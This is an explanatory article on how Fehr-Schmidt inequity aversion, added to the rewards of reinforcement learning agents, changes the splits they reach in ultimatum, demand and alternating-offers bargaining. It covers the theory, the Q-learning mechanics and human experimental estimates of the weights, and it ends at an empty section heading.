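# Inequity aversion in the reward of reinforcement learning agents and its effect on bargaining

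## The bargaining games, the learning agents and the inequity-aversion formula

Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal payoffs. Economists use it to explain why people in bargaining experiments turn down money, and computer scientists have since added it to the rewards of reinforcement learning agents. These are programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring them the most reward, and each normally counts only what it receives itself. When two of them divide something, the responder may learn to accept almost any offer, since a little is better than nothing, and the proposer may learn to keep nearly everything. Adding a penalty for inequality to the reward can change what each agent learns and the split they settle on.

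Researchers mostly study how inequity aversion affects bargaining between learning agents in three small games from economic theory. In each, two players have a fixed sum to divide, say 100 units.

### Three ways to divide 100 units

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. Experiments with the game go back to *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982), by Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze.

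Game theorists solve the game by backward induction, which starts from the last move. Suppose that both players are selfish, caring only about the units they receive, and that they can divide the sum only into whole units. The responder moves last. It accepts an offer of 1 unit, because rejecting would give it 0, and it accepts any larger offer for the same reason. The proposer can work this out in advance, so of these offers it prefers 1, which leaves it 99. If the proposer offers 0, the responder gets nothing whether it accepts or rejects. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) point out in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* that a smallest unit of money therefore gives the game two solutions. Either the responder accepts 0 and the proposer offers 0, keeping 100, or the responder rejects 0 and the proposer offers the smallest unit, keeping 99. People, by contrast, mostly offer between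 40 and 50.

Both solutions are subgame-perfect equilibria, meaning that each player's plan is a best reply to the other's at every point where it might have to act. A Nash equilibrium is weaker, requiring only that neither player can gain by changing its own plan alone, and the ultimatum game has many of them. For example, if the responder plans to reject everything below 50, the proposer does best to offer 50, and the responder then has no reason to change its plan. Backward induction rules this out because a selfish responder who was actually offered 20 would lose 20 units by refusing, and so would not carry out the threat. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, make the general point that an opponent can dismiss a threat unless carrying it out would serve the player who makes it. Many simulations blur this distinction because the responder chooses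 an acceptance threshold, the smallest share it will accept, before it sees the offer, and so never has to decide whether to refuse an actual offer of 20.

In the demand game, both players claim a share of 100 units at the same time, so neither moves last. Each gets its claim if the two claims add up to 100 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* trace the game to a 1953 paper by the mathematician John Nash, which is why it is also called the Nash demand game. Any pair of claims that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, whether 50 and 50 or 99 and 1, because a player who asks for more gets nothing and a player who asks for less gets less. *Artificial agents learning human fairness* (de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) points out another equilibrium, in which both players claim all 100 units and get nothing, since no positive claim can earn anything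 against a claim of 100. Theory therefore predicts no particular split between selfish players, and an equal split between selfish learners would not contradict it.

In the alternating-offers game, a responder who rejects a proposal makes the next one, and the two players keep swapping roles until one of them accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round without agreement reduces the value of an agreement to a fraction δ of what it was, and this fraction represents the players' patience. Binmore and colleagues set out the theorem that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, which shows that selfish players have a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which they agree immediately.

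The first proposer's share follows from one line of algebra, which Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, spells out. Call the share σ. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer one round later and then gets σ, but of a sum that has shrunk to δ, so refusing is worth δσ. The proposer has to offer exactly that much and keeps the rest:

σ = 1 − δσ, and so σ = 1/(1 + δ).

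The first proposer keeps about 67 of the 100 units when δ is 0.5, about 53 when it is 0.9, and barely more than 50 when it is 0.99. If δ were 0, refusing would leave nothing to divide and the proposer would keep everything, as in the ultimatum game. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the ultimatum game as the alternating-offers game cut down to one round. When the players differ in patience, the more patient one gains. The first proposer's share is then (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is its own patience and δ₂ the responder's, so a proposer with a patience of 0.9 takes about 91 units from a responder with a patience of 0.5.

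Binmore and colleagues note an exception when the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents and their patience, δ, exceeds 0.99. Any division can then be the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because a player who expects *x* cents next round will refuse *x* − 1 cents now whenever δ is larger than (*x* − 1)/*x*, and that ratio is at most 0.99, its value for the whole dollar. A simulation with 100 whole units and agents this patient therefore has no unique prediction to test against.

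### How a learning agent arrives at a split

Reinforcement learning is a procedure by which an agent might learn from experience to reach the equilibrium that rational players would reach. In each round the agent observes a *state*, the information it has about its situation, and chooses an *action*. It then receives a number, the *reward*, and enters a new state. Its *policy* is the rule that determines which action it takes in each state, and learning means changing that rule to increase the reward it receives over time.

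*Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an ultimatum game in which the proposer can offer 30, 50 or 80 units out of 100, and the responder chooses one of the same three numbers as the lowest offer it will accept. The state is what both of them did in the previous round, so there are nine states. The agents use Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q-values, one for each action in each state. A Q-value is a running estimate of the long-run reward that follows from taking that action in that state. An agent usually picks the action with the highest Q-value, but in one round out of a hundred, on average, it picks at random. Without this *exploration*, it might never find out that another action brings more reward.

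After every round the agent corrects the one estimate it has just used:

new Q = (1 − η) × old Q + η × (reward + γ × best Q in the new state).

The learning rate η sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Computer scientists usually write it as α, but economists use that letter for something else in the fairness formula. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count relative to the current round's reward. These simulations typically use η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

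Suppose a responder's Q-value for a threshold of 30 is 240. The proposer offers 30, the responder accepts, and the best Q-value in the new state is 260. The term in brackets is 30 + 0.9 × 260 = 264, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards it, to 0.9 × 240 + 0.1 × 264 = 242.4. If the responder had instead set a threshold of 50, also with an estimate of 240, the deal would have failed and the reward would have been 0. With the new state again worth 260, the term in brackets would be 234 and the estimate would fall to 239.4. After enough rounds like these, a selfish responder learns to set a low threshold.

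The last term can reverse this. If refusing leads to a state worth 300, because the proposer has tended to raise its offer after a refusal, the bracket comes to 0 + 0.9 × 300 = 270 and the estimate for the high threshold rises to 243, above the other estimate. A responder that values future rewards may therefore refuse 30 units without any concern for fairness, whereas one with γ at 0 compares only 30 with 0. So a fair split between learning agents does not by itself show that anything other than self-interest produced it.

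A second complication is that the standard guarantees for learning rules of this kind assume a Markov decision process, a problem in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Garrido-Merchán stresses that an agent in a game faces such a problem only while the other player's policy stays fixed. When both sides learn, each adapts to an opponent that is itself changing, so the guarantees no longer apply. This is why the evidence on bargaining agents comes largely from simulations rather than theorems.

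### The formula

Most fair-minded agents in this literature use a formula that Fehr and Schmidt proposed for people. Let *x*ᵢ be the money that player *i* receives in a game with *n* players. The player's utility, the number it tries to make large, is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over all the other players *j*. The first sum adds up how far others are ahead of player *i*, the second how far they are behind. With two players the formula shrinks to

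Uᵢ = xᵢ − α × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

and at most one of the two penalties applies at a time. The envy weight α is the loss per unit by which the other player is ahead, and the guilt weight β is the loss per unit by which the other player is behind. Weights can differ from player to player.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. A player who is ahead and hands over one unit loses that unit but narrows the gap by two, so the player breaks even when β is 0.5. At a β of 1, the player would be willing to destroy one of their own units just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. A β below 0 would describe someone who enjoys being ahead. They believe that such people exist, but leave them out because they would hardly affect the outcome of the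 games they study. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up one unit if this makes the other player lose more than (1 + α)/α units, which is 1.25 units when α is 4 and about 2.67 when α is 0.6.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives typical human estimates of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. Suppose two players, each with an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.3, split 100 units 70/30, a gap of 40. The proposer is ahead and gets 70 − 0.3 × 40 = 58. The responder is behind and gets 30 − 0.6 × 40 = 6. Guilt this strong does not make the proposer generous, since an equal split would give it only 50. Envy has a larger effect because it makes the responder reject low offers. The responder accepts 30, since 6 is better than the zero that follows a rejection, but it would reject an offer of 20, which would be worth 20 − 0.6 × 60 = −16 to it.

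With more players, dividing by *n* − 1 keeps the penalties from growing merely because there are more players to compare with. If three players with the same weights receive 60, 30 and 10, the middle player loses 0.3 for each of the 30 units by which it trails the first and 0.15 for each of the 20 units by which it leads the third, so its utility is 30 − 9 − 3 = 18. The gap between the other two does not affect its utility. Fehr and Schmidt call this kind of inequity aversion self-centred.

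The formula is deliberately crude. Each further unit of inequality lowers a player's utility by the same amount, which Fehr and Schmidt concede may not be fully realistic. The formula also treats equality as the fair outcome. That is natural in a laboratory where strangers draw their roles at random, but much less so where one side has a better claim. De Jong and colleagues report that people offer less to richer opponents and accept less from poorer ones. The formula needs only the players' payoffs, which is convenient for a programmer, but it doesn't explicitly account for the intentions behind an offer, which Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge matter to people.

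### Shaped reward and material payoff

To make a selfish agent inequity-averse, the programmer computes the penalties after each round and subtracts them from the agent's reward, leaving the learning rule unchanged. In the Q-learning update for the accepted offer of 30, the reward is therefore 6 instead of 30. In games where rewards arrive at different times, the comparison must include past rewards. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) describes a method that compares running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

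Two numbers now belong to every agent in every round. The material payoff is what it actually receives, in money or goods. The shaped reward is what the learning rule tries to increase. For a proposer and a responder with the weights above, they come apart like this:

| Outcome | Material payoffs (proposer, responder) | Shaped rewards (proposer, responder) | Average material payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
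| Equal split | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50 |
| 70/30 split | 70, 30 | 58, 6 | 50 |
| 80/20 split | 80, 20 | 62, −16 | 50 |
| 99/1 split | 99, 1 | 69.6, −57.8 | 50 |
| Rejection | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Material payoffs are the right measure of whether inequity aversion made agents better bargainers. When the responder learns to refuse 20 units, its shaped reward rises from −16 to 0, so the training curve improves even though the two agents together lose 100 units. Moving from a 70/30 split to an equal one raises the total shaped reward from 64 to 100, but the total material payoff stays the same. Shaped rewards are also unsuitable for comparing different kinds of agent. A selfish responder with 30 units scores 30 and an inequity-averse one with the same 30 units scores 6, only because the programmer set α to 0.6.

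Another fairness reward has the same problem. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) give their agents a separate bonus whenever both receive the same amount, including when a deal fails and both receive nothing. When only fairness counts, responders choose the threshold that makes the deal fail about as often as either of the other two thresholds. These agents are perfectly fair if judged by the bonus alone, but Zhang and colleagues keep payoff and bonus in separate tables, so the lost payoff remains visible.

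### Why maximising the sum is not enough

An agent can care about others without minding inequality. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) compares selfish, inequity-averse and utilitarian agents. A utilitarian agent's reward is the average of what all agents receive. This reward is a sensible way to get agents to cooperate in many tasks, but it is useless for deciding how to split a fixed sum, as the last column of the table shows. Every agreement that uses up the 100 units yields an average of 50, so a utilitarian proposer has no reason to prefer an equal split to 99/1.

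A utilitarian responder is, if anything, easier to exploit than a selfish one. A selfish responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer of nothing, whereas a utilitarian one strictly prefers to accept, because a rejection would deprive the proposer of 100 units. An agent that cares only about the worse-off player, the standard that de Jong and colleagues call egalitarian social welfare, would offer 50 as proposer but would accept an offer of 1 as responder, since a rejection would leave both players with nothing. Unlike these agents, an envious responder can prefer nothing for both players to a little for itself, so a proposer that would rather keep 99 units has to take the possibility of rejection into account.

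## Theory of the split when players dislike inequality

Backward induction works the same way for inequity-averse players as for selfish ones, except that inequity-averse players compare utilities instead of amounts of money. If both players in the ultimatum game know each other's weights, only two of the four weights affect the split: the responder's envy weight and the proposer's guilt weight.

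### The responder's threshold and the proposer's switch

Suppose the proposer offers *s* of the 100 units, and *s* is below 50. The proposer keeps 100 − s, so the responder is behind by 100 − 2s, and accepting is worth

s − α(100 − 2s).

Rejecting is worth 0, because both players then have nothing and there is no gap between them. The responder therefore accepts when s(1 + 2α) is at least 100α, which makes its acceptance threshold

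s′ = 100 × α/(1 + 2α).

At an α of 0.6, the threshold is 60/2.2, or 27.3 units. Fehr and Schmidt, who derive the threshold, point out that even quite small envy weights produce large thresholds. It is 20 units when α is one third, 25 when α is 0.5, 33.3 when α is 1 and 44.4 when α is 4. It never reaches 50, however large α is, because an equal offer leaves nothing to envy. Above 50, the responder gets the larger share, so guilt replaces envy. As long as its β is below 1, accepting still gives it positive utility, so it accepts.

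The proposer's side is just as short. If it keeps *x* units, and *x* is at least 50, its utility is

x − β(2x − 100) = 100β + (1 − 2β)x.

Each further unit the proposer keeps changes its utility by 1 − 2β. When β is 0.3, each unit adds 0.4, so the proposer offers exactly the responder's threshold. When β is above 0.5, each further unit lowers the proposer's utility, so it offers 50 regardless of the threshold. When β is exactly 0.5, it is indifferent between all offers from the threshold up to 50.

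The offer thus rises smoothly with the responder's α but jumps when the proposer's β passes 0.5, because the formula is linear in the gap between payoffs. In the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, a linear formula predicts that the proposer gives either nothing or half. Fehr and Schmidt concede that this prediction is inconsistent with the data. They address this by letting guilt grow faster than the gap, so that a proposer may prefer to give an amount in between.

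With the typical human weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the theory predicts a split of about 73/27 instead of 99/1, with no rejections. Envy makes the responder's threat to refuse 20 units credible, because the responder is better off with nothing, so the proposer offers enough to secure a deal. If the players can divide the sum only into whole units, the proposer offers 28, since an offer of 27 is worth −0.6 to the responder and an offer of 28 is worth 1.6.

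A low rejection rate therefore doesn't show that the envy weight has no effect, although a proposer that learns by trial and error will have some offers rejected before it learns to offer enough. The responder's training curve would also be misleading, because the whole gain of 27.3 units is in material payoff and none of it is in shaped reward. At the threshold, accepting gives the responder a shaped reward of exactly 0, the same as a selfish responder gets from accepting an offer of 0.

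The threshold also extends to more than two players. In a variant by de Jong and colleagues, *n* − 1 agents take portions of the sum one after another and the last agent receives what is left. The agent with the smallest share then accepts as long as it gets at least

100 × α/(nα + n − 1).

With three agents and an α of 0.6, the threshold is 15.8 units, a little under half of an equal share, compared with a little over half for two agents. Averaging envy over all the other agents weakens the protection somewhat.

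### Proposers who do not know the responder

Suppose that a share *q* of responders has an α of 0.6, that the rest are selfish, and that a selfish proposer cannot tell them apart. The proposer's best offer is then either nothing or 27.3 units. If it offers nothing, only the selfish responders accept, and it earns 100(1 − *q*) on average. If it offers 27.3 units, everyone accepts and it earns 72.7. The higher offer is better when *q* exceeds 27.3%.

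This percentage matches the offer because the proposer gives up 27.3 units for certain by making the higher offer, and loses all 100 with probability *q* by offering nothing. The same rule holds for any α, so the more envious these responders are, the more common they must be before the proposer makes an offer they will accept. If their α is 4, they must make up more than 44.4% of the population. Guilt lowers this threshold. For a proposer with a β of 0.3, offering nothing is worth 70(1 − *q*) and offering 27.3 is worth 59.1, so the proposer switches to the higher offer when *q* passes 15.6%.

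Rejections can occur in equilibrium because the proposer does not know whether the responder is envious. If 20% of responders are envious, a selfish proposer offers nothing, one negotiation in five fails, and the two players together receive 80 units on average. If 30% are envious, the proposer offers 27.3 units and no negotiation fails. Selfish responders receive the same offer, although they would have accepted zero. The average loss from failed negotiations is greatest when the share of envious responders is just too small to make the proposer raise its offer.

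Fehr and Schmidt chose a mix of responders to fit the results of ultimatum experiments: 30% have an α of 0, 30% an α of 0.5, 30% an α of 1 and 10% an α of 4. Apart from the equal split, each offer in the table below is the smallest that one of these groups will accept. The last two columns show the proposer's utility from an accepted offer multiplied by the chance of acceptance.

| Offer | Responders who accept | Selfish proposer's average utility | Average utility with β = 0.25 |
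|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30 | 22.5 |
| 25 | 60% | 45 | 37.5 |
| 33.3 | 90% | 60 | 52.5 |
| 44.4 | 100% | 55.6 | 52.8 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |

The selfish proposer offers a third of the sum because this maximizes its expected earnings, even though one responder in ten refuses. A proposer whose β lies between 0.235 and 0.5 offers 44.4% of the sum so that the remaining tenth of responders also accept. A proposer with β above 0.5 offers half, as before.

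The distribution of α in this population matters more than its average, which is 0.85. A proposer who treated every responder as average would offer 31.5 units. Responders with an α of 1 or more would reject that offer, so only 60% would accept and the proposer would earn about 41 units on average instead of 60. A simulation that gives every responder the same α therefore leaves out much of the proposer's problem.

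Envy protects a responder only if its refusal prevents the unequal outcome. When several responders see the same offer and the deal goes through if any one of them accepts, refusing just gives the deal to another responder. Fehr and Schmidt prove that in this case there is always an equilibrium in which a proposer without very strong guilt offers nothing and every responder accepts, however envious they are. A higher offer is possible in equilibrium only if every responder would refuse anything lower. For responders with an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.3, the highest such offer is 20.7 units when there are two of them and 7.7 when there are nine. If even one of the responders has no envy, it falls to zero. If two or more proposers instead bid for one responder, the responder gets the whole sum, regardless of anyone's weights.

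### The same threshold in the demand game

In the demand game nobody can reject an offer, but a player can get the same effect by claiming too much. Suppose one player claims 75 units. The other can claim 25, which is worth 25 − 50α to it, or claim more and leave both with nothing. The second player prefers the 25 if α is below 0.5 and is indifferent at 0.5. Above 0.5 it would rather both get nothing, so claims of 75 and 25 are no longer an equilibrium.

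A pair of claims that adds up to 100 units is an equilibrium only if the smaller claim is at least 100α/(1 + 2α), where α is that of the player making the smaller claim. This is the same threshold as in the ultimatum game. Selfish players can settle on any split. Two players with an α of 0.6 can settle only on splits between 27.3/72.7 and 72.7/27.3, which rules out 20/80 but allows 30/70. Ruling out 30/70 takes an α above 0.75, and ruling out 40/60 takes an α above 2. De Jong and colleagues reach the same figure of 27% by adding an explicit step in which each agent sees the result and can still cancel it.

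Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* sets out the payoffs for a version in which players can claim only 25, 50 or 75 units. Its fair-minded players have the same weight for α and β. When a fair-minded player with a weight of 0.75 meets a selfish one, the aversion to inequality removes the equilibrium that gives the selfish player 75 units. The equilibrium that gives the fair-minded player 75 remains, because the selfish player still prefers 25 units to nothing.

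Guilt does not remove the rest, even though a weight of 0.75 is well above the proposer's switch at 0.5, because the units a player gives up by lowering its claim in this game stay unclaimed instead of going to the other player. Against a claim of 25, a fair-minded player with this weight gets a utility of 37.5 from claiming 75 and 31.25 from claiming 50, so it keeps the larger claim.

Envy can also create an equilibrium that selfish players do not have. If both players claim 75, both get nothing, and a selfish player would do better by claiming 25 instead. Two players with an α above 0.5 would each rather get nothing than get 25 while the other gets 75, so neither gains by lowering their claim alone, and the deadlock is an equilibrium. With these three claims and two fair-minded players whose weight is 0.75, the equal split and the deadlock are the only equilibria in which each player makes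 a definite claim. Theory alone does not predict which one players will reach, but Torsell's simulated learners end up at the equal split almost every time.

### Alternating offers

A responder in the alternating-offers game already has some bargaining power without envy, because it can refuse and make the next proposal itself. Inequity aversion changes both what an offer is worth to it and what the next proposal is worth. Suppose both players have the same α, β and δ, with β below 0.5, and that every proposer offers the same share. Write *y* for this share as a fraction of the sum. The responder, who is behind, gets a utility of

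(1 + 2α)y − α

from accepting. If it refuses, it becomes the proposer one round later, keeps 1 − y and is ahead, which is worth

δ[(1 − β) − (1 − 2β)y].

The proposer offers just enough to make these equal, and solving for *y* gives

y = (α + δ(1 − β))/(1 + 2α + δ(1 − 2β)).

With δ at 0.5, α at 0.6 and β at 0.3, the responder's share is 0.95/2.4, or 39.6% of the sum, compared with 33.3% for a selfish responder. At this split, accepting and waiting are worth the same to the responder. Accepting 39.6 units while the other player keeps 60.4 is worth 39.6 − 0.6 × 20.8, or 27.1. Keeping 60.4 units a round later is worth half of 60.4 − 0.3 × 20.8, which is also 27.1. Setting δ to 0 leaves α/(1 + 2α), the threshold in the ultimatum game.

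The formula assumes that delay shrinks the whole utility, including the penalties. This holds whether the players discount their utility or the sum itself shrinks, because the gap between the two shares shrinks along with the sum. The formula also fits a reinforcement learner that applies its discount factor γ to the shaped reward, provided that each round of bargaining is one step of learning. If the sum shrinks as well, the patience in the formula is the product of the two factors. Subgame perfection, the requirement that each player do the best it can from every round onward, also suits such learners, since Garrido-Merchán identifies it with Bellman's principle of optimality, which underlies the Q-learning update.

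Kohler and Schlag (2017), in *Inequality aversion causes equal or unequal division in alternating-offer bargaining*, find that the first proposer in this game keeps (1 + α − βδ)/(1 + 2α + δ(1 − 2β)), which is what the formula above leaves for the proposer. They also prove that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium when β is below 0.5. Their proof shows that the highest and lowest utilities a first proposer could get in any equilibrium satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution, so the two are equal. Agreement is immediate, as it is between selfish players.

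If β is above 0.5, neither player wants more than half, so they agree on an equal split at once. At exactly 0.5, Kohler and Schlag find several equilibria. With a δ of 0.5 and an α of 0.6, for example, the first proposer may keep 61.4 units or 50, and is indifferent between the two. A simulation with β set to 0.5 therefore has no unique prediction to test.

Envy and guilt move the split in opposite directions. The table shows the responder's share out of 100 units when both players have the same weights.

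| Patience δ | Both selfish | Envy only (α = 0.6) | Guilt only (β = 0.3) | Both (α = 0.6, β = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27.3 | 0 | 27.3 |
| 0.25 | 20.0 | 34.7 | 15.9 | 33.7 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 40.7 | 29.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.9 | 47.4 | 48.4 | 46.3 | 48.0 |
| 0.99 | 49.7 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 49.8 |

Guilt on its own makes the split less equal when it is too weak to make the proposer generous. Kohler (2012), in *Guilt causes equal or unequal division in alternating-offer bargaining*, explains that a responder who refuses an offer hopes to take the larger share in the next round. Guilt makes that larger share worth less to the responder, so the proposer offers less.

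With both weights present, the responder gets more than a selfish one would by

100 × (1 − δ)(α − δβ)/((1 + δ)(1 + 2α + δ(1 − 2β)))

units. The split is therefore more equal than between selfish players whenever α exceeds δβ. Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that β is no larger than α guarantees this for any pair of inequity-averse players who are at all impatient, but nothing forces a programmer to respect the assumption. The factor 1 − δ makes the difference vanish as the players become more patient. At a patience of 0.9 it is already down to 0.7 units, which would be hard to tell from noise in most simulations, and a near-equal split between patient agents says almost nothing about their rewards. A test of inequity aversion in this game needs impatient agents.

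Ewerhart's *The Effect of Sunk Costs on the Outcome of Alternating-Offers Bargaining* also finds that the split between inequity-averse players shifts towards equal division, as long as neither has invested anything beforehand. If one player has invested more in creating the sum, the split shifts in that player's favour.

The shaped rewards are again a misleading measure of how much money the players receive. In the example with a δ of 0.5, the inequity-averse responder receives 39.6 units but has a shaped reward of 27.1, while a selfish responder receives 33.3 units and has a shaped reward of 33.3. Kohler and Schlag show that whenever guilt is weak, neither player's utility is higher than that of a selfish player in the same position, even though one of them usually receives more money than the selfish player would.

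### Envy as a bargaining tactic

Since the responder's threshold rises with α, even a designer who only wants money has a reason to make a responder agent envious, and would choose the largest α available. Raising α from 0 to 1 brings the responder 33.3 units in the ultimatum game, raising it from 1 to 4 brings 11.1 more, and any further increase adds less than 5.6. If the proposer knows α, the responder loses nothing by having a higher α, because the proposer never makes an offer that the responder would refuse.

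The same incentive exists in the alternating-offers game, where it applies to both players. *Envy can promote more equal division in alternating-offer bargaining* (Kohler, 2012) shows that a player's share rises with its own envy, and the solution for guilt shows that the share falls with the player's own guilt. In the following table, both players have a patience of 0.5 and are selfish, except that one has a single weight, on either envy or guilt.

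| Change to one player | Responder's share |
|---|---|
| None | 33.3 |
| Responder has α = 0.6 | 43.6 |
| Proposer has α = 0.6 | 28.2 |
| Responder has β = 0.3 | 27.8 |
| Proposer has β = 0.3 | 36.1 |

An envious first proposer ends up with 71.8 units instead of 66.7, even though it has the larger share in the final split. It gains because it would refuse a poor counter-offer, so the responder can expect less from rejecting the first offer. Envy can therefore make the outcome less equal when only the stronger side has it. A designer who wants the agent to earn as much money as possible would give it strong envy and no guilt, so that it objects only to inequality that goes against it.

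The tactic is limited because the formula never makes an agent hold out for more than half. Two agents can therefore still agree on an equal split even if both designers choose an enormous α, whereas agents with a fixed demand of 70 units each would never agree. But this works only if an equal split is available. If the players can divide the goods only 70/30 or 30/70, an agent with α above 0.75 refuses the 30 share, so two such agents both get nothing.

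More seriously, a responder's envy raises the offer only if the proposer knows about it. Suppose enough responders have an α of 0.6 that selfish proposers offer everyone 27.3 units. If a designer sends in a responder with an α of 1 and cannot announce it, the agent refuses the standard offer and the designer gets nothing. A selfish responder would collect 27.3. If the two players meet repeatedly, the proposer may learn from the refusals and raise its offer to 33.3, but the responder loses 27.3 units with each refusal and gains only 6.1 more from each later agreement, so it needs four or five improved rounds to make up for one refusal. Kohler notes a related problem in alternating offers, where uncertainty about a player's envy can delay agreement because the player can prove it only by refusing an offer at a loss.

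Evolutionary game theorists have studied almost the same question using the indirect evolutionary approach. In their models, players choose according to their preferences, but how many offspring they have depends on their material payoffs. Selection thus acts like a designer who sets an agent's reward and judges it by how much money it brings in. According to Torsell, in the first such model, by Güth and Yaari in 1992, fair-minded players displaced selfish ones in the ultimatum game, but only because each player could observe the other's type. Huck and Oechssler later found that the refusal of very low offers can persist even when players know only how common each type is. Kim and Lee studied bargaining over a sum of unknown size and found that inequity aversion spreads when players recognise each other's type, but not when they are uncertain of it. The case for a high α is therefore strong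 when the other side can inspect the agent or has dealt with it often, and weak when the two meet once as strangers.

### Guilt weights above 1

When β exceeds 1, an agent that is ahead can raise its shaped reward by destroying its own units, because each unit destroyed adds β − 1. With a β of 1.5 and a 70/30 split, the agent with 70 has a shaped reward of 70 − 1.5 × 40, or 10. Destroying 40 of its units would leave both players with 30 and raise its shaped reward to 30. De Jong and colleagues rule out such weights for this reason.

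The damage depends on the rules of the game. A proposer in the ultimatum game can destroy units only by causing a rejection, so it offers half. A responder with a β of 1.5, however, turns down any offer above 75, since an offer of 80, for instance, is worth 80 − 1.5 × 60, or −10. In the demand game, agents can leave units unclaimed by claiming less, and this waste can become permanent. Against a claim of 25, an agent with this β gets a utility of 0 from claiming 75, 12.5 from claiming 50 and 25 from claiming 25. Two such agents can settle on 25 each and leave half the sum unclaimed, and neither would want to change its claim alone. With Torsell's payoffs, the borderline case is a weight of exactly 1, where all three claims are worth the same against a claim of 25, so the pair of low claims is already an equilibrium.

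As the group grows, there is a smaller range of β in which a player will give units away but not destroy them. When a player who is ahead of everyone gives one unit to another player, the gap between those two narrows by two and every other gap narrows by one. Fehr and Schmidt show that with *n* players, giving becomes worthwhile only when β exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two players, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. Destroying a unit narrows every gap by one, so the threshold for destroying units is 1 for any group size. In a group of ten, a designer who wants an agent to share its lead with individual others without destroying units has to choose a β between 0.9 and 1.

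## Experiments with people on fair splits and on bargaining agents

### What people offer and refuse

In ultimatum game experiments, people offer far more than selfish players would, who would split 100 units about 99/1. In the first experiment, by Guth and colleagues in 1982, students offered a little over a third of the sum on average, and a little under a third when they played again a week later. Later offers have mostly been higher. *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game* reports that offers usually range from 40% to 50% and that responders tend to reject offers below 30%. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40% and an average rejection rate of 16%.

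Responders reject few offers mainly because proposers seldom make low ones. The economist Colin Camerer reports in his 2003 survey *Behavioral Game Theory* that responders reject roughly half of offers below about 20% of the total. At that rate, a proposer who offers 20 out of 100 units earns 40 on average, while one who offers 45 is almost always accepted and earns close to 55. A selfish proposer who knew how people respond would therefore also make high offers, so high offers are weak evidence that proposers feel guilt.

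Behaviour also varies between societies. In the studies that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled, it varied more among responders than among proposers. The range is much wider outside industrial countries. For *In Search of Homo Economicus*, Henrich and colleagues (2001) had people in 15 small-scale societies play the game. Average offers ranged from 26% of the stake among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara of Indonesia. In some groups hardly anyone refused even very low offers, while in others people often refused offers above half. An agent with an α estimated from students in rich countries would refuse offers that most Machiguenga accept. If its β is below 1, it would also accept any offer above half, unlike some people in these societies.

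### How experimenters infer the weights

If the smallest offer a responder will accept is *s* units, their α is s/(100 − 2s), which is the threshold formula from the theory solved for α.

| Smallest share the responder accepts | Implied α |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 2 |
| 45 | 4.5 |

Experimenters usually see a person's answers to only a few offers, so they learn a range for α rather than an exact value. Someone who accepts 30 and refuses 20 has an α between 0.33 and 0.75. Someone who accepts 50 and refuses 40 has an α above 2, with no upper limit. The average for a population therefore depends heavily on the α the researcher assigns to its toughest members. If Fehr and Schmidt had given the most envious tenth of their population an α of 10 instead of 4, the average would have been 1.45 instead of 0.85, but the lowest offer these responders accept would have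 risen by only about 3 units.

Proposers' offers reveal less about β, because an offer also depends on what the proposer expects the responder to refuse. An offer of 40 may come from a selfish proposer who fears rejection, or from one who doesn't fear it but would feel guilty offering less. Shaked (2006), in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*, adds that an offer of half shows only that β is at least 0.5, and 40% of the proposers in the data Fehr and Schmidt used offered half.

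A choice that nobody can veto measures β more cleanly. Suppose a person can either keep 100 units while someone else gets nothing, or have both receive the same smaller amount. If the person is indifferent when that amount is 70, their β is 0.3, because 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 70.

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles. They put the mean α at 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642, and the mean β at 0.331. Their α is well below Fehr and Schmidt's average of 0.85, while their β is close to the 0.315 that Fehr and Schmidt's population implies. An earlier version, which Nunnari published as a working paper, gave slightly lower means and found that estimates differ a lot between studies and individuals, and depend on the task and who takes part.

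Copying the two means into a pair of agents would not reproduce human bargaining. An α of 0.467 gives the responder a threshold of about 24 units, and a β of 0.331 is too weak to make the proposer offer more than that, so the predicted split is 76/24. Human proposers offer 40 to 50 units. Part of the difference comes from very envious responders, who can push offers up even when they are a minority. The data give the least precise estimates for these responders' weights.

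### The dispute over what the weights measure

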